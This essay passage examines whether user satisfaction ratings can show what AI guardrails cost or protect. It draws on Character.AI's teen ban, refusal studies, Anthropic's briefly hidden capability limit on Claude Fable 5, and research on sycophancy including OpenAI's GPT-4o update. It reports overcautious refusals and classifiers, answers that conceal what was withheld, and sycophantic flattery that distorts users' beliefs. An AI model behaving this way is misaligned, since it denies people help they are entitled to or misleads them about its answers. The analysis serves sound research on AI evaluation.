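Sometimes the guardrail itself removes the people it most affects. Character.AI runs an app on which people talk with invented characters. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, and said it would work on other activities for them (Fortune, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company had 20 million users and would lose about 10% of them because of the change. That is two million people, the same share as the 100 leavers among 1,000 users.

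Character.AI apologised to the younger users it was shutting out and told them that most of them used the product "in ways that stay within the bounds of our content rules", according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Its reason for the ban was that regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

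A survey of Character.AI's chat users that December would officially have included none of the teenagers it had banned. Some were probably still chatting, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the app, notes that they could easily sign up with a false age. But the survey would have counted them as adults, and they were the teenagers the ban had affected least.

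Researchers have since looked on Reddit for accounts of the ban. People can post there whether or not Character.AI lets them chat. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. It calls the ban "much-needed" but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell".

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts about several chatbots that a language model had classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some of the writers wanted apps to block sexual material for minors but still allow the conversations they used for comfort or creativity. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because of their age. Another had quit a platform that asked to verify their face because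 they feared being hacked or identified. An age check can therefore drive away people who object to the check itself, whatever they think of the restriction.

The same posts also contain reasons to think a ban could help. One writer had been using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people. Another described a character that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Teenagers like these may be better off without the app, but a survey of the remaining users would miss their gains as well as other teenagers' losses.

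Do and colleagues tried to measure the distress that such changes cause. They compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended people's AI companions. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 cases, the researchers had enough Reddit posts and comments to compare the 90 days before the change with the two weeks after it, using three unrelated communities to adjust for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, and the odds for stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the uncertainty range includes no change. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the change took away something that sustained the relationship, as a ban on chatting does.

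These are averages over many different events, so they do not give the effect of the Character.AI ban on its own. They may also be too high, because people who post in a companion app's community are probably more attached to the app than most users are, and because the researchers counted a change only if it cut off access altogether or had provoked a documented negative reaction. Reddit posts can show that the excluded group includes people in distress, but they are no better than app-store reviews for estimating how many.

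Parents could describe some of what happened to the teenagers, but they see only part of it. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared how parents and teenagers discuss AI companions on Reddit. Both groups mentioned companions crowding out other relationships about equally often, but the parents mostly meant that their child talked to them less, not that the child had less contact with friends.

Character.AI now seems unlikely to provide a better answer, since it declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

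### People who never used the product

Even a survey of every past and present user would leave out people who are harmed by a guardrail but don't use the product. For example, 50 pharmacists might use a chatbot to check doses, each serving 40 patients a day. If a new guardrail makes the chatbot withhold the figures, the pharmacists have to look them up elsewhere, which takes a few minutes each time. They may find this a minor nuisance and keep giving the chatbot four stars. The 2,000 patients who wait longer every day have no account, so the survey would miss them even if all 50 pharmacists answered.

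A guardrail can also benefit people outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude firmly judged someone in the user's life, calling the person "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship. A guardrail against such verdicts would partly protect the partner or relative being judged, who does not get to rate the answer. A survey that leaves out non-users can therefore miss a restriction's benefits as well as its harms. To include non-users, researchers have to identify them and either ask them or measure the effect directly, for example by timing the queue at the pharmacy.

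### What weighting, follow-up and exit surveys can repair

Survey researchers have several ways to correct for missing people. One is weighting, which counts some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. A company can often tell from its logs which users its guardrail blocked. In the example where 30% of affected users answered, those users were a tenth of all users but supplied a quarter of the responses. If the company counts them as a tenth, it gets the correct average of 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2, or 3.98. Weighting can therefore correct a survey that exaggerates the harm as well as one that understates it.

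Weighting works perfectly in this example only because all the affected users feel the same. Suppose instead that 80 of them rate the product 2 and leave, while the other 20 find a way around the guardrail, rate it 3.5 and stay. The true average for all 1,000 users is 4.01. If the company weights the 20 who stayed to represent all 100, it gets 4.13 and misses more than half of the drop in satisfaction. If nobody from a group answers, as with the under-18s whom Character.AI excluded, there are no answers to weight.

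Researchers can also follow up with people who did not respond, usually by choosing some of them at random and trying much harder to reach them, perhaps with a phone call, a payment or a single short question. In the survey with a 10% response rate and an average of 4.2, suppose the company picks 100 users who did not respond, gets answers from all of them, and finds an average of 3.8. The best estimate for all users is then 0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 3.8, or 3.84. Those 100 answers would correct the result more than another 10,000 replies to the pop-up.

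If only half of those 100 answer, the follow-up is less conclusive, but it still narrows the gap between the worst-case bounds on the overall average from 3.6 points to 1.8, ignoring sampling error. It can also suggest the direction of the bias. If people who replied only after the follow-up are less happy than those who replied at once, people who never reply may be less happy still.

Exit surveys ask people why they are leaving, usually when they close an account or cancel a subscription. They can reveal reasons the company had not considered, such as fear of a face scan, but many people never see one because they just stop opening the app. Exit surveys also need a comparison group, because some users would leave anyway. If 50 of 1,000 users leave in a normal month and 130 of 1,000 leave in a month with the guardrail, the guardrail probably drove away about 80. The company can compare the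 two groups' reasons for leaving, but it would have to contact leavers again later to learn how the 80 fared.

A company that plans to exclude users knows in advance whom it will lose, so it can prepare to follow up with them. Character.AI announced its ban almost four weeks before it took full effect. In that time, a company could draw a random sample of the users it was about to exclude, get permission from them and their parents to stay in touch, and record how they were sleeping, how they felt and whom they talked to. It could then ask the same teenagers the same questions a few months after the ban, when they would no longer appear in any survey of its users.

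## What users can see of what was withheld

The third premise of the satisfaction argument is that users can tell what a guardrail withheld. Even a survey that reaches everyone affected can record only the losses they noticed. When a chatbot openly refuses a request, the user knows she has no answer and usually rates the refusal harshly. She tends to rate a pleasant but vague answer much higher, even though it may have told her nothing she needed.

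### Open refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured the penalty for open refusals in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest and was right 88% of the time on a test set. Its categories included ethical refusals, which decline a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical refusals, which decline because the model lacks the ability or the information, for example when someone asks for today's gold price.

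| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won when the other answer was ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical warning, followed by an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. The gap remained when Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt. Pasch did not adjust for what people asked for, which may explain part of the gap. Pasch suggests that users take a technical refusal as a limit of the machine and an ethical one as a judgment of themselves. Users seem to mind a warning much less than a missing answer, since answers with an ethical warning did about as well as ordinary ones overall. Their win rate is somewhat inflated, though, because some of the competing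 answers were refusals.

The penalty for refusing depended partly on the wording. Ethical refusals won 9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of extra length, presumably because longer refusals more often include an explanation or an alternative. A closer match to the prompt added 1.6 points. Users were also more forgiving when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful and 7% on the others. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts that received ethical refusals.

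Refusals on flagged prompts were probably justified more often than other refusals, although a flag does not prove that refusing was right. Yet they won only four more times in every hundred, and still lost 43% of the time. One reason may be that the person rating a refusal is the person who wanted the answer. If a chatbot will not help a man write a threatening letter to his neighbour, the man rates the refusal even though the neighbour is the one who benefits from it.

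The Arena's visitors are not typical users, since they chose to test chatbots. A user who sees only one answer may judge a refusal less harshly, because she doesn't know whether another model would have done better.

### Partial compliance

Users react differently when the chatbot hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 American participants to rate eight answers each. Each question came with a motive the participant was to imagine having. For "How do vaccines work?", the harmless motive was research for a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written five answers to each question in advance: a full answer, a partially compliant one and three kinds of open refusal. The table gives the average ratings on scales from one to seven, calculated from the study's regression results.

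| Answer | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.4 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.4. The transparency ratings are the most direct evidence against the third premise. Participants rated how transparent each answer seemed about the decision on what to disclose. The researchers had told GPT-4o to make the partially compliant answers vague and never to mention a limit, yet participants rated these answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, and far more transparent than flat refusals.

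Participants did notice a difference, rating partial compliance lower than full answers for satisfaction, helpfulness and compliance with the request. But the questions were easy, such as how to make fire without matches, and an answer to that is obviously vague if it doesn't include a method. Each participant also saw full answers to four other questions for comparison. A patient asking about an unfamiliar drug would have neither advantage.

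Participants preferred full answers to flat refusals even when they had a malicious motive. Adding up the study's coefficients gives satisfaction ratings of about 5.4 for full answers and 2.4 for flat refusals with a malicious motive, and about 5.7 and 1.7 with a harmless one. Participants with a malicious motive therefore rated flat refusals slightly higher than those with a harmless motive did, but still three points below full answers. Zheng and colleagues write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but their coefficients show the opposite for flat refusals once all the relevant terms are included.

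This is weaker evidence than the Arena study that users penalise correct refusals, because the participants were playing roles and most of the answers could have done little damage. For example, one malicious character wanted to know the benefits of a balanced diet so that he could advertise a fad diet. Refusing him would protect hardly anyone, so a participant could reasonably think the chatbot should answer.

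Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer assistants may refuse less often or more tactfully. People's dislike of being refused probably changes more slowly than the models do, so the order of the ratings is more likely to hold than their exact values.

A company that chose guardrails by user satisfaction alone would pick partial compliance over open refusal. Zheng and colleagues also recommend partial compliance, as a way to keep users safe and engaged. But they measured how participants felt about the answers, not what they learned or whether they would have looked elsewhere for the missing information. The nine models they tested seldom used partial compliance, and the reward models they tested, which score answers during training, often ranked it below open refusal. If a company replaced those scores with users' own ratings, it would train its model to hide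 refusals.

### Two guardrails that withhold the same fact

A gardener burns a sulphur candle in his greenhouse to kill mould, then asks a chatbot how many hours to wait before going back in. A guardrail on toxic gases removes the number from the answer. Under one version of the guardrail, he gets a sound paragraph about opening the vents and keeping pets away. Under the other, he gets the same paragraph plus the sentence "I have left out the waiting time because of a rule on toxic gases."

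The second answer is at least as useful as the first, because it contains everything in the first and also tells him to look for the number elsewhere. But he may well rate it lower, since he now knows that he didn't get what he asked for.

In an invented example of the mistake, a thousand gardeners ask the question under each version. With the extra sentence, they rate the answer 3.5 out of 5 on average, and 900 of them check the packet. Without it, they rate the answer 4.1, and 500 check the packet. The company sees that leaving out the sentence raises satisfaction by 0.6 points, but not that 400 more people are guessing when the air is safe to breathe.

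Neither Pasch nor Zheng and colleagues compared answers that differed only in whether they told users something had been withheld, because their open refusals also contained less information than the competing answers. Adding one sentence of disclosure might lower satisfaction only slightly, as the Arena results for ethical warnings suggest. A company could test this by withholding the same fact from all users and telling a random half of them that it had done so. Any difference in satisfaction would then come from the notice.

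### Claude Fable 5

Developers may hide a restriction for safety reasons, because people with bad intentions can also use a notice to learn where the limits are. Anthropic gave a version of this reason in June 2026, after putting both visible and invisible restrictions in the same product.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as the most capable model it had made generally available. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests and frustrate some users. At launch they blocked almost all biology queries, but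 Anthropic relaxed this limit in August.

Anthropic described another restriction in the model's 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch announcement. It applied to the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original wording, that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but with reduced effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes another part of the original text, where Anthropic added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests."

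Anthropic wanted the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), enforcing the ban through safeguards avoided helping the developers most willing to break it.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Ready (2026) objected that ordinary companies now train AI models too. He had trained one himself for a small travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he would have "no way of knowing" whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Depending on the cause, he could rephrase the question, abandon the idea or try another company's model.

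In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology were within Anthropic's rights, even if they frustrated people. But he objected to a model becoming less intelligent without notice, and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well. Other critics objected to the AI research restriction itself, and making it visible would not answer that complaint. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who thought the restriction would increase the imbalance of power because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research.

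Within two days, Anthropic apologised and changed the design. Requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". It now called this the wrong trade-off and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. Goldman reports that Anthropic also warned users they might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

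The reasons for hiding the intervention had some merit. If the visible version blocks more harmless requests, some people lose help they would have received under the hidden one. In return, everyone it blocks finds out and can go elsewhere. Anthropic has kept the visible design for later models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it promises a notice at every fallback and a label showing which model answered (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation*).

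### What a survey would have shown

A survey of all Fable 5 users would have shown almost nothing under either design, because even a one-point loss on 0.03% of answers lowers the average by only 0.0003 points. Anthropic could instead have asked about only the affected answers, roughly 300 in every million. Suppose users rate an unrestricted answer 4.2 out of five, a visible fallback 3.2 and a hidden restriction 3.9. These numbers are again invented, but they follow the pattern that Zheng and colleagues found. The hidden restriction appears to do less than a third of the damage of the visible fallback, but the ratings can't show whether it actually does less. It might, if the weakened Fable 5 is still better than Opus 4.8. It might also do more, because an engineer who doesn't know about the restriction could spend two days on a weak suggestion that she would otherwise have checked against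 another model.

Suppose that 30 of the 300 requests are false positives from people like Ready. If the restriction is visible, they can complain that a travel app is not a frontier model, and Anthropic invites such reports because they help it narrow the safeguards. Users who can't see the restriction can report only that the answer was poor. Anthropic can still review a sample of requests for mistakes, but it can't rely on the people with the most reason to point them out. A low number of complaints would then be weak evidence that false positives were very rare.

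Announcing a hidden restriction can also lower the satisfaction of people it never affects. Once Ready had read the system card, he had a reason to suspect any bad answer about his AI components, even if the restriction had never affected his work. A survey that week might have recorded a drop far larger than 0.0003 points. Some of that drop would have reflected real harm, because people who can't trust an answer have to take time to check it, but the drop would not have measured how much help the restriction withheld.

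Ready and Lambert were responding to what they had read in the system card, not to a bad answer. If Anthropic had published nothing, neither would have had that reason to complain, and the restriction would have looked less harmful in a survey. Relying on satisfaction surveys therefore gives a company some incentive not to disclose what its guardrails do.

### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

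Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A shopper can judge a shirt's colour before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it. But a patient whose surgeon removes his appendix may feel the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so his satisfaction with the operation is poor evidence that it was necessary.

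Many chatbot answers are partly credence goods, meaning that users can't fully judge their quality even after using them. A programmer who asks for a script can run it and see whether it works. A woman who asks which of her medicines interact badly may get a list of three when there should be four, and she can't tell from the answer that one is missing. If she feels dizzy a week later, she may blame the heat. Her five-star rating reflects how quick, clear and courteous the answer was, and she would have given a complete list the same rating.

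The third premise is therefore more plausible for some guardrails than for others. Satisfaction ratings will probably reflect at least some of the loss if a restriction makes code fail, but they may not if it makes an AI training run take twelve hours instead of ten, because the engineer has never seen the ten-hour run. The GOV.UK Chat results from the opening section fit this pattern, since users liked faster answers but their satisfaction did not rise with accuracy.

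Buyers of credence goods often have someone else check the quality. A house buyer pays a surveyor, and a patient asks for a second opinion before agreeing to surgery. For the list of medicines, a pharmacist who knows all four interactions could compare the answers with and without the guardrail. The woman's judgment would still be useful for things she can assess, such as whether she understood the answer.

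A user who believes a company would tell her about any restriction has good reason to treat an answer without a notice as complete. If the company shows notices for some restrictions and hides others, as Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch, the notices can mislead her. A researcher who had seen the biology notices could reasonably have assumed that no notice meant no restriction.

### Getting used to a restriction

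Sometimes users know exactly what a guardrail took away, and their ratings still recover because they stop wanting it. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Users who adapt in this way may report no dissatisfaction even though the guardrail still withholds what they once wanted.

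The economist Amartya Sen used a health survey from Bengal to show that self-reports can miss deprivation. In 1944, the year after a famine, nearly half of the widowers surveyed described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen wrote that he thought the widows reported less ill health because they had learned to accept deprivation as normal, not because they were healthier.

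Losing a chatbot feature is trivial by comparison, but ratings could follow the same pattern. If a company stopped its assistant from discussing users' blood test results, satisfaction might fall from 4.2 to 4.0 in the first month and return to 4.2 by the sixth. The company could then say that users had adjusted. They might have found a better source, in which case the guardrail would now do them little harm. They might instead have stopped trying to understand their results and forgotten that the assistant ever helped. Or the unhappiest users might have left. The ratings could recover in all three cases, but only the first supports the claim of no lasting harm.

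A change in preferences is not always a sign of harm. A teenager who loses access to Instagram at night may be angry for a week and then find that she prefers to sleep. It would be odd to dismiss her new preference just because a restriction led to it. One way to test such a preference is to lift the restriction and see what people do. If the teenager could use Instagram at night again and chose not to, after trying both, her choice would be much better evidence than her satisfaction during the block.

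In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang report giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and following them for 18 months. Access alone made little difference. Nearly half of the students who received it never used it, and almost none of the others spent much time on blocked foreign news sites. If the experiment had ended there, it would have seemed that censorship kept the students from very little that they wanted.

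But Chen and Yang also gave some of the students temporary incentives to read foreign news, including quizzes with prizes for correct answers. These students read more of it, and they kept doing so after the incentives ended. They became better informed about events that the Chinese media had censored, and their views of the government and the economy changed. Their demand for foreign news had been low partly because they had not known how valuable it would be to them.

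State censorship differs from a chatbot's guardrail in purpose and scale, and most guardrails withhold nothing as important as the news. The experiment is still relevant because most of the students did not bypass the censorship, even though they knew it existed and could have done so for free. If a company removes a restriction and few people use the restored feature, it cannot conclude that the restriction was harmless, because users may need a reason to try the feature first.

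The second result could also mean that the incentive created a taste for foreign news instead of revealing one the students already had. A free trial can do that for almost any product. The students' continued reading is good evidence that they came to value it, but it doesn't show how much they had lost before they tried foreign news, or that their lives went better afterwards.

### Learning by comparing products

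A defender of satisfaction measures can reply that many people use several chatbots and will notice when one leaves out useful details that another includes. The woman with the incomplete list of medicines might ask a second assistant the same question and see the fourth interaction. She would then rate the first assistant lower or stop using it. Not every user needs to make the comparison, since a few reviewers can do it and publish the result.

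Comparison works best when people can put the same question to both products, only one product has the restriction, and the better answer is easy to recognise. Coding often meets these conditions, since a programmer can give two assistants the same bug and keep the fix that passes her tests. Comparison also works for open refusals, as Pasch found when ordinary answers appeared beside them.

Comparing chatbots is a poor way for users to discover withheld information if all the leading products withhold the same thing, which they may do for good safety reasons. A user who gets the same three drug interactions from three chatbots will become more confident in an incomplete list. Comparison also works poorly for rare questions, because someone who asks about drug interactions once a year has little chance to learn which assistant handles them well.

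Even with two answers side by side, users may choose the worse one. In Pasch's data, longer answers won more often, and a long answer can still omit the detail that matters. Users may also prefer the answer that flatters them. A comparison helps only if the user can judge the difference, so it does not fully solve the problem of credence goods.

Even experts would have found it hard to detect Fable 5's hidden restriction by comparing the model with its competitors. A researcher might have asked Fable 5 and a competitor's model the same question and found that the weakened Fable 5 still gave the better answer. She would have been satisfied, and right to prefer it, but she could not have learned how much help the restriction had removed without comparing that answer with one from an unrestricted Fable 5.

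Anthropic can compare the model's performance with and without some of its safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, it reports 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. A user who saw only Fable 5 would have had good reason to be pleased with it, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

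## When AI users rate highly what does not serve them

The fourth premise of the satisfaction argument is that users give higher ratings to what benefits them more. To test this, researchers have to measure the benefit separately and compare it with the same people's ratings, which few studies of AI assistants do.

### A maths tutor with and without a guardrail

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then sat an exam without books, notes or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam tested what students had learned from practising.

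The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions, which differed only in the help available during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to help with the problem. The last group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a guardrail that let it give hints but not the full solution. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

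After each exam, the students answered a short survey. The table gives each group's scores and compares the two AI groups' answers with those of the group without AI.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| How much they thought they had learned | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How well they thought they had done in the exam | – | No clear difference | Better |
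| How useful they found the practice | – | No clear difference | More useful |
| Exam minutes they would give up for AI help | – | 2.2 more | 3.7 more |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. But in the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most or all of that loss. The best estimate for GPT Tutor is a loss of about 1%, though the data are consistent with a loss of up to 9%.

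Students mostly used GPT Base to get answers. In the first session, two-thirds of their opening messages either pasted in the question or asked for the answer. This was risky because GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the same thing. Its errors of reasoning lowered students' practice scores, but there is no evidence that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students copied the solutions without absorbing them.

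Bastani and colleagues conclude that students who used GPT Base did not perceive that they had learned less or done worse, but the survey was too imprecise to establish this. Students with lower grades the previous year tended to do worse in the exam and to rate their own performance lower, which gives a rough idea of how far self-ratings should fall when scores do. The published coefficients imply that a fall in scores as large as the one GPT Base caused would go with a drop of about 0.10 in self-rated performance on the study's statistical scale. The estimated drop for GPT Base users is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.17 to a rise of 0.13, so the students may have noticed none of their loss or all of it.

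The evidence of a mismatch is better for GPT Tutor. In the survey, its users rated their exam performance higher than students without AI rated theirs, although the two groups scored about the same. A school that relied on the survey would have credited GPT Tutor with an improvement that the exam did not show.

The students' answers were still useful. Students rated GPT Tutor above GPT Base on every question about the value of the session, and it was the better tool. A company that compared only these two products by survey would probably have kept the guardrail, and rightly. But it might have misunderstood why students liked GPT Tutor. Teachers had supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes for GPT Tutor, so it was more accurate than GPT Base as well as more restrained. To find out how students rate the restraint alone, the researchers would have had to give both tutors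 the solutions.

Both AI groups would have given up more exam time for help during the exam than the group without AI would have. This doesn't show that they were fooled, because AI had raised their scores whenever they could use it, so it made sense to want it in an exam. They could still have been wrong about what they had learned from it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give accurate answers or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how sycophancy affects people in conflict with someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, in a preprint.

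In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's voters had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the voters. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

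The table shows how people who received the sycophantic replies differed from those who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
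| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

People who received sycophantic replies also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

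The labels in the second experiment provide separate evidence that ratings can change even when an answer's effect on the reader does not. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. This label raised rated quality by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, as much as sycophancy had in the first experiment, but had no detectable effect on how participants judged the conflict or whether they wanted to repair it.

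Suppose a company adds a guardrail that stops its chatbot from automatically siding with users. If the live-chat result carried over, the average rating of the affected conversations would fall by about half a point, and the company might conclude that it had harmed its users. Now suppose the company adds a different guardrail that forbids any criticism of the user, in order to protect people in distress. A man who has read his sister's diary asks whether he should apologise, and the chatbot tells him that his worry for her was understandable. He gives the answer five stars and doesn't apologise to her. The survey would show no harm from this guardrail, or even an improvement.

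The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, with no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the rating gap comes from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval, which makes a neutral reply hard to write.

The live chat has a larger problem as a test of the fourth premise. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and the critical model found fault with everyone. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the critical model gave them the worse advice and they were right to rate it low. The imagined disputes avoid this problem to the extent that the Reddit voters were right about who was at fault. All three experiments also mainly measured people's intentions shortly after they read the replies, and people don't act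 on many of their good intentions.

### Thumbs up for Claude

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 real-world interactions that Claude users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each interaction by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm one user's theory that his relatives are spying on him, tell another whether she is a good person, or write every message a third sends to a new boyfriend.

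Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a thumbs up more often than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding ones. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

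Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, beyond the potential for one. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not really theirs. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Some of these users had lost money or ended relationships, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

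The low ratings from people who regretted their actions are partly circular evidence for the fourth premise. They suggest that users mark an assistant down once it has harmed them, but the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude drafted and 40 come to regret it, but only ten return to the conversation to say so. The classifier finds those ten and their thumbs-down ratings. The other 30 may have given a thumbs up when the draft looked good, and nothing in the data marks them as harmed.

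The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Sharma and colleagues point out. They could not observe how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user who gave a high rating might have liked the recipe at the start and been indifferent to the advice about her mother at the end. The classifier also made mistakes. The mix of people who give feedback may have shifted too, for instance if users who once pressed thumbs down over broken code stopped rating as models made fewer basic errors.

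Raw ratings matter most when a company trains its model on them, because the model then learns to produce more of whatever users approve of. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which is a system that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting answer, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as distorting as the average reply. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but a preference model that does not discourage distorting answers won't remove them.

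### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between favourable ratings of an update to GPT-4o and its testers' doubts about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs up and down as a new training signal. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

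Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

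OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

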